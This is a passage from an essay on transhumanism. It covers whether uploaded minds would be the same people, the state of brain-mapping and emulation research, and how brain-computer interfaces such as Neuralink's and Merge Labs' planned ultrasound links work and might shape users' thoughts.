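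Enhancement is also easier to reverse. A person can stop taking a drug, and a later generation could edit a gene back to its old form. The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that the choices of today's planners would put future people in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replies that descendants with better technology than ours could undo our work if they disliked it. But if an enhancement altered their desires, they might no longer want to undo it. There would still be people who could reconsider, whereas after a replacement with no human survivors, only the AI systems could decide whether to bring humans back.

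If AI replaces people outright, the few companies and governments that build it make the decisive choices, and nobody can opt out by declining to use it. Enhancement gives ordinary people more say, though they may feel strong pressure to enhance. Annas and colleagues report the biologist Lee Silver's prediction that parents will seek genetic advantages for their children as they now seek early schooling, so those who refuse may fear leaving a child behind. Bostrom would leave the decision to individuals and parents, partly because governments that took it over in the last century ran coercive eugenics programmes. Annas and colleagues would leave it to humanity as a whole. Under Bostrom's arrangement, each couple chooses changes for one child, but nobody decides what people should be like in 850 years.

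## Uploading: whether a copied mind is a surviving person

Every step of enhancement, however far it goes, leaves a person with a living body. After an upload, a computer would run a mind with somebody's memories, habits and affections, and in most versions that person's brain would no longer exist. Some people hope to escape death this way. Torres reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with Nectome, a start-up that would preserve his brain so that someone could later upload it. Peter Thiel told Ross Douthat in an interview that he would rather have his body and did not want "just a computer program that simulates me". His remark could reflect either of two doubts. The program might be someone other than Thiel, or it might have no experiences and so be nobody.

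### Scan-and-copy uploading

Scan-and-copy uploading starts with a brain that is dead or about to die. Brain cells begin to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply, so technicians would have to preserve them quickly. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, mention two methods. Vitrification cools the brain to a glassy solid without forming ice crystals, and plastination replaces its water and fat with plastic.

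The next step is imaging. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual method. Machines cut the preserved tissue into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up at least two billion terabytes of storage. Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

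A connectome is like a circuit diagram with no values written beside the components. To make it run, modellers need a rule for how each neuron behaves. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which the voltage V across a neuron's membrane follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, V_rest is the voltage at rest, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a pulse to its neighbours and resets. Modellers must find τ, R and a threshold for each kind of neuron, and determine whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that fix these values. Recordings from the living brain would help. Without them, modellers have to infer the values from the structure, and many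 sets of values may fit it.

Finally, the model runs with a real or virtual body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Zanichelli and colleagues would call it an emulation only if it produced behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either remember the holiday or say that it did not. A chatbot trained on a dead relative's messages is therefore not an upload, however convincing it is.

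### Gradual uploading

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known version of gradual uploading in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It measures the outermost layer of brain cells and writes a program that behaves as they do. The patient can press a button to switch back and forth between the layer and the program, checking that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and starts on the one below. By the end the skull is empty, the computer does all the thinking, and the abandoned body dies.

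David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, described a finer-grained version in his 2010 essay *The Singularity*. A tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns to imitate it and takes over its job, perhaps sending the processing to an outside computer by radio. It then does the same with another neuron, and so on until no biological neurons are left. In some versions the replacements stay inside the head, so the patient ends up with an artificial brain in a living body. In others, as in Moravec's operation, the body is left behind.

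Nobody can do anything like this. Surgeons would have to measure billions of neurons in a working brain without harming them, whereas scan-and-copy imaging can take as long as necessary because the tissue is dead. Existing devices that take over a small part of the brain's work are the closest to a first step.

### How far the science has got

The table shows the state of the work at the end of 2026. Its worm, mouse and human entries come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

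| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What they have run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten animals | Models in a simulated body that reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in a female brain; about 166,700 in a male brain and nerve cord | Both of these in full | Models of the whole brain, one of them joined to a simulated body |
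| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain, with only 104 neurons fully checked | Networks approaching human size, with simplified neurons and nobody's actual wiring |

Of all animals, the fruit fly has come closest to a complete upload. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a virtual fly that walked and groomed itself in a physics simulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, while Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 139,255 neurons. The neurons follow the leaky integrate-and-fire rule, and their connections never change, so the fly cannot learn or form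 memories. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for grading models, its fixed connections put it at the "pure simulation" end for plasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself. A human upload with the same limitation might keep memories from before the scan but could not form new ones.

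In September 2026 researchers published a second complete fly map. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord of a single male, so it includes the route by which the brain controls the body. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the work took ten years and involved 44 person-years of checking by hand. Within two days of publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had used the map to fly a virtual fly around the game Minecraft. Others soon followed, and *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists simulated flies that play Doom, park cars and trade Bitcoin. These demonstrations show how easy it has become to run a fly-sized network, but they are poor evidence that the network works as a fly does. Flies have no natural behaviour that corresponds to buying Bitcoin, so a programmer must have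 decided which neurons' firing would count as an order to buy.

The new results in mice and humans are much further from emulation. 刘 (2026), in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, reports a map that divides the mouse's motor cortex into 16 areas, using 547 tracing experiments. It shows where each area sends its signals, but not how individual neurons are wired. For humans, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. One of the main methods, functional MRI, measures blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. Such a model might predict brain activity well, but it would be a simulation in the sense above, based on data from roughly 100 people rather than one.

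Scale is part of the difficulty, since a human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping costs have fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent larval zebrafish work. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the project's findings, projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost of mapping a human brain to tens of billions of dollars.

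Cheaper mapping would still leave the parameters unknown. Nobody has individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's 302 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent such coverage in mammals for the foreseeable future. Modellers would have to learn how structure determines function in small animals and then apply that to people. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a model of a human brain is a few decades away. Better AI may well shorten that, since software already does most of the tracing, but it cannot replace the missing measurements.

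### What survival requires

Even if an upload is conscious and has all your memories, deciding whether it is you requires an account of what makes someone the same person over time.

The most popular accounts of personal identity appeal to psychological continuity. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) explains that on these accounts a future person is you if chains of similarity and causal dependence connect that person's mental states to yours. You need not remember being four, as long as you at eight remembered being four, you at twenty remembered being eight, and so on. An upload seems to qualify. It would remember your childhood because you did, although the causal chain would pass through a microscope and a computer instead of staying inside one brain.

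Derek Parfit accepted an account of this kind but concluded that identity is not what matters. Weir illustrates the reasoning with a "hemisphere upgrade", in which surgeons replace half your brain with silicon circuits. Most people feel that the patient who wakes up must either be you or not be you. Parfit thought this feeling assumes something like an indivisible soul, which he did not believe in. Without one, a person's survival is like a nation's. Historians can know everything that changed in England in 1066 and still have no answer to whether it was the same country afterwards, because there is nothing more to find out. If it is partly up to us whether to call the patient "you", nothing important can depend on the answer. But the continuity itself can matter, that is, whether somebody will remember your life, carry out your plans and love your children.

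On Parfit's view, an upload would have nearly everything that matters in survival, and a person who wakes up tomorrow morning would have no more than that. Weir notes that Parfit thought we should care about the continuities involved less than people usually care about their own survival.

Eric Olson thinks that we are living organisms. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, he starts from the observation that we seem to be made entirely of matter. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, as bodies do, but it cannot replace them all at once, and nobody can move it by sending information. If you telegraph a complete description of a dog, the dog stays where it was. Scanning a brain likewise leaves the organism where it was, whether intact, damaged or dead. Olson adds that nobody could truthfully say that a computer was once a microscopic embryo. Some philosophers say that we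 are brains instead of whole organisms, but a brain is also material, so that would not make uploading possible.

The usual objection to Olson's organism view is based on transplants. If surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, with your memories intact, most people would say that you had gone with it. Olson's view implies that you would stay behind in the original body, which is hard to believe. But the example does little to show that people would survive uploading, because the surgeons move an actual piece of brain.

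Enthusiasts often reply that a person is a pattern, which could exist first in a human body and then in a computer, as *Moby-Dick* exists in many printed copies. Olson answers that a pattern in this sense never changes. Chairs can go from a square arrangement to a circular one, but the square arrangement does not itself become circular. People change, for instance when they fall asleep, so a person can at most be a particular thing that has a pattern. Having a pattern gives no reason to think that this thing can move to a computer.

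Olson considers another defence more promising. On some theories, objects are made up of temporal parts, as a film is made up of scenes, and any collection of parts makes up an object. One such object would consist of you until midnight and a computer from midnight onwards. But that object would exist whether or not anyone uploaded you, as would countless others that join your past to somebody else's future. It is still unsettled which of these objects you mean when you say "I".

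### Two copies and one original

Torres argues that nobody could survive as a program, because programs are easy to copy. Suppose there were two copies of your upload. If both were you, you could be in France and China at the same time, and if one copy were deleted, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that although it might be possible to copy a mind, it isn't possible to copy a self, so nobody can upload themselves. Torres also quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who thinks that anyone who pressed the upload button would be committing "a very technologically sophisticated (and likely very, very expensive) form of suicide".

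Olson argues that if you were the same person as each of two uploads, the uploads would be the same person as each other. They plainly are not, so at most one of them is you. Neither has a better claim than the other, so it seems that neither is you. A single upload is made by exactly the same process, so it seems that it would not be you either.

The last step, from the case of two uploads to the case of one, is weak. When an amoeba divides, it no longer exists as a single organism, and neither half has a better claim to be the original. It doesn't follow that an amoeba that never divides also stops existing. Many defenders of psychological continuity reason similarly about people and require that the continuity not branch. On their view, you survive if exactly one upload runs but not if two do.

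Olson finds this condition arbitrary. The second computer might be in another country and have no effect on the first, yet switching it on would determine whether you live or die. Or suppose a scanner read your brain harmlessly and someone then started an upload from the scan. Two people would be continuous with you, so under this condition you would cease to exist, and a new person with your memories would have your body. If Martians were secretly scanning you now, this could happen at any moment. A defender of uploading could add that the original survives whenever the body does, but then bodily continuity matters after all, and the defender has to explain why it matters only when the body still exists.

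Parfit's better reply was that if one upload would be about as good as ordinary survival, adding a second cannot make the outcome as bad as death. He agreed that neither of two uploads would be you, and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Torres's puzzles about France and China are not a problem for this view, because the uploads are two different people, one in each place, and each preserves what matters in your life.

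Others hold that identity survives copying and can branch. The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo argued in 2015 that a person's consciousness could continue in both the original brain and an upload, so someone facing a harmless scan should expect to go on as both. The philosopher David Lewis had earlier proposed a way to avoid the contradiction of one person being two. On his view, there were two people all along, who shared one body and one past until the copying, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This is consistent, but it means that the number of people in a room today can depend on whether a technician copies one of them next year.

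The harmless scan is still a difficulty for all these replies. Very few people would agree to have their brain destroyed after a scan had produced a perfect upload, even if they were told that the upload was feeling well. If the upload is not you while you are alive, it seems odd that it should become you once you are killed. Parfit would have to say that your reluctance is largely a mistake, though by then you would also have had an hour of experiences that the upload lacked. I think the example shows only how people would feel.

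In Olson's own example, there is no reluctant original. Two societies hold the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica to question, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough, while the Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself. Neither could do anything different from the other to get what it wants. Anyone who believes in uploading has to accept that bringing a person back is the same as making a perfect replica, or else explain how they differ.

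### Whether gradual uploading is safer

Many people who would refuse a scan feel better about Moravec's operation, which has no moment when one mind stops and another starts. Chalmers called gradual uploading "certainly the safest method", and argued for its safety by imagining surgeons who replace 1% of a brain each month. It is hard to believe that any one month's operation kills the patient, and if none does, the person with the fully artificial brain after 100 months is the same person who began the procedure.

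This argument is stronger than the one about 34 generations of enhancement, because identity, unlike resemblance, doesn't fade over many steps. If the patient in January is the same person as the patient in February, and so on through every month, the last patient must be the same person as the first. A critic therefore has to deny that every monthly operation preserves the patient. Parfit would say that somewhere in the middle there is no answer to whether the patient is still the same person.

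Wiley and Koene think it is a fallacy to prefer the gradual method to scan-and-copy. They compare the two using an imaginary third procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which an artificial neuron sits beside every natural one and a master switch swaps them all at once. To make the comparison fair, they assume that scan-and-copy also produces a physical brain of artificial neurons, identical atom for atom to those produced by the other two procedures.

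They first compare scan-and-copy with instantaneous replacement. The obvious difference is where the new brain ends up, but even an artificial neuron inside the skull is a few thousandths of a millimetre from the one it replaces. It would be absurd for a person to survive a move of 93 centimetres and die in a move of 94, so distance cannot matter. Then they compare instantaneous with gradual replacement. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing 86 billion would take about 1,000 days. Surgeons could do it in a year, a day or a second, and it would also be absurd for survival to depend on an exact speed. If neither distance nor speed matters, both methods preserve the person or neither does.

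Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement affects whether ordinary things survive. A car that gets a new part every few months is still the same car, but if a garage discarded every part in one night and built the same model from new ones, the result would be a different car. A tree can likewise survive having its cells replaced over years, but not all in an instant. Weber also points out that many small differences, none of which matters alone, can add up to one that does, so the lack of a sharp boundary between gradual and instant replacement does not show that the two are alike.

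Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters because of "immanent causation", in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. A rock is round today largely because it was round yesterday. If a statue crumbled and someone rebuilt it perfectly from the dust, the result would be a replica, because the original would not have kept itself in existence. In gradual replacement, each new neuron joins a working brain, and the old and new parts together produce what the brain does next. When every part changes at once, hardly any of the old brain is left to produce the new one's states. In scan-and-copy, scanners and factories transfer the mind.

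Weber's reply answers the charge of fallacy by giving a principled reason to trust one method and not the other, but it does not prove that gradual uploading works. Principles that hold for cars and trees may not hold for minds, and someone who thinks that psychological continuity is enough will not care whether the causes ran through a scanner. There is a simpler reason to prefer the gradual method. Olson observes that if a person could be uploaded all at once, it would presumably be possible to do it gradually too. Gradual uploading therefore works on every plausible account on which sudden uploading works, and it also works on some accounts on which sudden uploading fails. A patient who is unsure which account is true has a reason to choose the gradual method, provided that three years of brain surgery is not itself too dangerous.

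### The identity dilemma

Weir argues that the usual case for uploading depends on two incompatible ideas about identity. People want to upload because they hope to enjoy the long and splendid life that follows, and it would not be enough for somebody very like them to enjoy it. If Parfit is right, this hope makes sense only on the intuitive view that being the same person is a deep fact beyond any continuities. But people believe uploading would work because they hold the revisionary view that a person is just a set of continuities, which a computer could preserve. Parfit says that on this view personal survival does not matter.

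Weir sees three options for transhumanists. They could accept the revisionary view and explain why survival matters anyway. They could accept the intuitive view and explain why the deep fact, or the soul, would transfer to the machine with the data. Or they could stop giving their own survival as the reason. Weir thinks that the main attempts at the first two fail, and that the third would appeal to far fewer people and favour less radical changes.

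The dilemma is most open to question where it relies on Parfit. Even if a nation's survival is only the continuity of its people, territory and customs, patriots care deeply whether their country survives, and it would be strange to tell them that they had made a metaphysical mistake. People might care about their own survival in the same way. Still, Weir is right that enthusiasts cannot promise escape from death in the full ordinary sense and then defend the promise by denying that there is such a sense.

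Dropping one's own survival as the reason for uploading is the most relevant of the three options for humanity as a whole. Someone might welcome uploads as heirs who would keep up human friendships, quarrels and music, even if every original had died. They would need to explain why the heirs should be copies of people and not AI systems raised on human culture. The best answer is probably that a copy inherits much more of an actual human life, including the parts nobody wrote down.

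### Uploads without experience

The accounts above assume that the upload is conscious. Olson points out that this is a separate assumption, because if no computer could support a conscious person, nobody could become one by uploading. An upload without experience might still greet your friends, express worry about money and insist that it was conscious. That wouldn't show that it was, because an accurate copy of a brain that says "I am conscious" will say so too.

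Moravec's button has the same defect. A good program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the layer it replaces, so the patient will report that nothing feels different whether or not something has been lost.

Chalmers argued that a patient's experience would survive if surgeons replaced the neurons one by one with silicon ones. If silicon could not support experience, it would either vanish at one particular neuron, which is hard to believe, or fade gradually. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see only the dimmest colours while sincerely reporting that they were as bright as ever. Chalmers thought it much more likely that the experience would stay the same throughout. But people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain are blind and firmly deny it. Chalmers could reply that such patients also have impaired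 reasoning, whereas the patient in his example reasons perfectly, which makes the error much stranger. His argument gives some support to the idea that uploads could be conscious, but it assumes that artificial neurons can do everything important that real ones do, which nobody has shown.

The opposite view is that consciousness requires life. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that only a living body, which constantly maintains itself against decay, can have experiences, and that even a perfect AI mimic would have none. They write about AI systems, but their argument should also apply to uploads, which would not metabolise either. They base it on biological idealism, a theory in which experience is fundamental and living bodies are how it appears from outside, and they accept that evidence alone cannot decide between such theories. One could doubt that computers feel anything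 without accepting biological idealism.

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold an intermediate position, that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, not on the program it runs. In their view, an ordinary computer running a flawless emulation of a brain would have practically no experience, while a machine built from artificial neurons and wired like a brain might have a good deal. If they are right, whether eight billion uploads felt anything could depend on the hardware they ran on.

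### If everyone uploads

If everybody now alive uploaded, leaving no biological humans, and the uploads were conscious, the accounts would describe the result very differently.

| Account | Everyone uses scan-and-copy | Everyone uploads gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, with no branching allowed | Everyone survives, until someone runs a second copy | The same |
| Branching identity | Everyone survives, some of them several times over | The same |
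| Parfit | What matters continues about as well as in ordinary life | The same |
| Weber | Everyone dies, and lifelike successors replace them | Everyone could survive |
| Olson | Everyone dies, and lifelike successors replace them | Everyone dies, at the latest when the body does |
| A soul or other deep fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

On Olson's view, whether a person survives gradual uploading depends on the version. An organism might survive with artificial neurons, as it survives with an artificial hip, for as long as the rest of the body stayed alive. Moving the mind out of the body would be fatal. The rule against branching would also have odd effects in a world of uploads, where copying would be routine. Every time an upload ran a duplicate of itself, one person would cease to exist and two would begin.

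The biological species would be gone on every account, so the accounts differ only on whether the people would survive. On Olson's account, eight billion people would have died, and nobody would mourn them because each successor would believe it was the person who had died. The successors would start with human values, but competition among copies could erode them.

Much also depends on when people upload. A healthy woman of 30 who undergoes a destructive scan risks perhaps 50 years of life on the disputed theory that the upload will be her. If she waits until she is dying, she risks very little, because she would soon have died anyway. A population that had children, grew old and uploaded only at the end of life would keep the biological species going whether or not the theory was right. If everyone uploaded in the same year, everyone's survival would depend on the theory, and none of the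 uploads could find out whether it was right.

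## Joining brains to AI systems

Merger would connect a person's brain to an AI system rather than take the mind out of the brain, as uploading would. The person would clearly still be alive, at least early on, but it would be less clear how much of the resulting thinking was theirs. That depends on how close the connection is, and people use "merging with AI" to describe four cases that have little in common.

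The loosest form of joining is reliance. Someone may consult a chatbot all day or be unable to find the way home without a phone, but the information still passes through eyes, ears and fingers. Billions of people live like this, and Sam Altman argued in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that it already counts as merging. A control device is a brain-computer interface that replaces a mouse, a keyboard or a voice. Signals travel from the brain to a computer, and the results come back on a screen or through a loudspeaker. Nearly everyone who has one of these devices is paralysed or has lost the ability to speak. In a two-way link, an AI system's output would enter thought directly, so that a fact or a plan would come to mind. In a mostly artificial mind, added parts would do most of the thinking and the brain would contribute a little. Nobody has built a two-way link of this kind or a mostly artificial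 mind.

Journalists often blur the differences. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes him as having AI fused into his brain, unlike people who use it through chat windows. But the implant let Arbaugh move a cursor, which he could use to open a chat window like anyone else's.

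### Otto's notebook

The best argument that reliance is already a kind of merger is the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if something inside Otto's skull did the same job, everyone would call it part of his mind. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

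Clark and Chalmers thought an object must meet certain conditions to count as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also accepted the entries when he wrote them, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was necessary. A phone's contact list meets the conditions about as well as the notebook. A chatbot meets them less well, because it produces statements its user has never considered, and a sensible user checks them. It is more like a well-read friend. Clark and Chalmers would not rule out even a friend as part of someone's mind, given enough trust, but few people should trust a chatbot that much.

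Two other philosophers, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that a thing can be connected to a mind without being part of it. The dispute matters less than it seems to the question of whose mind results, because Otto is the one who wants to see the museum whether his mind stops at his skull or includes the notebook. But the thesis does make tampering more serious. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone who secretly rewrites a page has altered his beliefs as well as his property.

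### How a control device works

The device first has to detect signals from neurons. When a neuron fires, it causes a tiny change in voltage that a nearby electrode can pick up. Neuralink's surgical robot sews flexible threads with 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand.

Software called a decoder then turns the firing into a command. A simple decoder for a cursor calculates

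v = W·r + b

where r is a list of how much activity each electrode has just recorded, v is the cursor's velocity, and W and b are numbers that the software has to learn. To learn them, it shows the user a target and asks the user to try to move towards it. Since the software knows where the target is, it can adjust W and b until the calculated velocity points the right way. More recent decoders use neural networks, but they learn from the same kind of exercise. The signals drift from day to day as the electrodes shift slightly and individual neurons become louder or fainter, so users have had to repeat the exercise often.

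Speech takes an extra step. In the system that Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the user is trying to make. A language model then finds a likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. In outline, the software chooses the words w that give the highest value of

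P(signals | w) × P(w)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the brain signals. The second measures how common the words are in ordinary English, and does not depend on the user's brain. Suppose the signals fit "a cold pier" twice as well as "a cold beer", but the language model rates "a cold beer" a hundred times more likely. The software will favour "a cold beer" by 50 to 1. It will usually be right, but a user who meant "a cold pier" will have to correct it.

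Electrodes work best right beside neurons, but pushing them deeper risks injury and scarring. They also cover very little of the brain. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, a company working on a rival method, puts the share captured by 1,000 electrodes at 0.001% at most. If each electrode picked up five neurons, the share would be closer to 0.000006%.

Ultrasound covers far more of the brain. Active neurons draw in extra blood, and sound waves scatter off the red blood cells, so a computer can map where the blood is going. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives a resolution of about 100 micrometres. In mouse cortex, a cube of that width would contain about 120 neurons, so the method detects the activity of small groups of neurons. Blood also responds slowly, and Zhang puts the effective delay at one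 to two seconds. A person who picks a target on a screen every second would already be on the next target when the signal arrived.

### What users can do

The longest record of daily life with a speech implant comes from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted four arrays of 64 electrodes each. Card and colleagues report that he used them at home for over 3,800 hours in less than two years, with no researchers present. He talked to his family, wrote emails and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. His own sentences were harder to decode. The software got 53.3% of them entirely right, he corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% that were wrong. Some errors were hard for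 anyone else to spot. He marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, but only he knew which part was wrong, because the sentence reads fluently.

Neuralink has implanted its device in more people than the other projects described here. It had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when US regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant is still experimental. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes a participant, Nick, who uses his cursor to direct a robot that feeds him. In a separate Neuralink study of speech, reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant reached 75 words per minute in the first week.

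A smaller American company, Paradromics, implanted its first long-term participant in June 2026. By September, according to Paradromics (2026), she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company also found distinct patterns for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined. Decoding imagined speech might one day spare users some effort, but a device might also pick up sentences its user never meant to say aloud.

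Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. A common formula is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) / time

where N is the number of targets on the screen. With 1,025 targets, each correct choice is worth ten bits. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second would then mean about 68 correct choices a minute and no mistakes.

| System | People | Electrodes or channels | Cursor, bits per second | Words per minute |
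|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | 1,024 | 11.32 at best | 75, with 5.8% of words wrong, in one person |
| UC Davis, from Card and colleagues | 1 | 256 | 2.9 | 56 on average in daily use |
| Paradromics | First participant, June 2026 | Hundreds | No user figure | No user figure |
| People without paralysis | | | 8–10 with a mouse | 36 typing on a phone; 160 in conversation |

The last row combines Tesla North's figure for mouse users with the typing and conversation speeds in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Laboratories set different tasks, so small gaps between systems mean little. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives a much higher rate for the company's device, over 200 bits per second, but that figure measures how much information the hardware can carry, and the company obtained it before any long-term participant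 had used the device.

Other methods are slower but more accurate or safer. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a person with a spinal cord injury who typed 22 words per minute on an imagined keyboard, with only 1.6% of words wrong. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* reports that researchers decoded typing from nine volunteers without surgery.

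All these users still have their own minds. The software contributes something, as a secretary does when tidying the grammar of a dictated letter, but it could come to contribute more. SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026) reports that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, after which some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. The company also showed a cursor that jumps straight to the target the software predicts the user wants. That software is still inferring the user's own intention. If a later version offered a finished reply to an email before the user had thought of one, the user would be approving an intention that came from the software.

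### Why writing to the brain is harder

A two-way link would also have to put information into the brain. Doctors already do this in simple forms. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve and let many deaf people follow speech. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in *Science* that a paralysed man handled objects with a robotic arm about twice as fast when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch. Neuralink wants to restore sight by stimulating the visual parts of the brain. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists a human study as upcoming and a blind cat named Kaya as the first recipient.

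These examples all concern the senses, where scientists know roughly what to stimulate. The brain areas for touch form a rough map of the body, so a current at one point may feel like pressure on a particular finger. Scientists have no such map for a thought such as "my friend is probably lying". The pattern for that thought probably involves neurons scattered across the brain, and it probably differs between people because it depends on everything else each person knows.

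A decoder only has to find a pattern of activity that reliably accompanies an attempt to move left, and it can ignore the millions of neurons it cannot detect. Writing information into the brain is harder because the device has to produce the right activity in the right cells. An electrode's current spreads to nearby tissue, including fibres that run to other regions, and too much current can damage tissue or set off a seizure. Training is also harder. Researchers can train a decoder by asking a person to try to say "water" a hundred times. To train a device to write the idea of water, they would have to stimulate the person's brain repeatedly and ask what came to mind.

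Mistakes are also easier to catch when a device only reads brain activity. If a decoder prints the wrong word, the user sees it on the screen, but if a device wrote a false memory, the user would remember something that had never happened.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs is the company most openly committed to a two-way link. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. Its founders include Altman, in a personal capacity, and three scientists: Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, based on interviews with the founders, reports that they want to reach many more neurons than electrodes can, without pushing anything into brain tissue.

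Their first line of research combines ultrasound with specially designed proteins. The proteins would attach to neurons and change with the neurons' activity, and ultrasound could detect these changes much more clearly than it detects blood flow. Ultrasound can also alter neurons' activity, so in principle one device could both record and change it. An early version might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

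At its launch the company had a plan and its founders' earlier research, but no working product. Shapiro's laboratory had published work on imaging and controlling cells with sound, and Norman and Aflalo had built ultrasound devices at a non-profit organisation, Forest Neurotech. The company would not say how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but notes that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ultrasound systems that both read and modulate the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Zhang. Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take many years.

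OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) adds that such interfaces will need AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. This is sensible, and the speech decoder at Davis already does it. But the noisier the signal, the more the software has to guess, and in a two-way link it could send its guess straight back into the person's brain. Suppose someone half-forms a wish to leave a job, and the software completes the thought and returns it as a clear resolution, with reasons. The person may well take the resolution for their own, whereas they could see that advice on a screen came from somewhere else and argue with it.

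A person with a two-way link to an AI system would still have a mind recognisably their own if they could tell which thoughts had come from outside and had time to reject them. People have always picked up ideas without remembering where they came from, and an idea can become someone's own after they have thought it over, so receiving thoughts from an AI system would not necessarily make the resulting mind the system's.

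### When the added parts do most of the thinking

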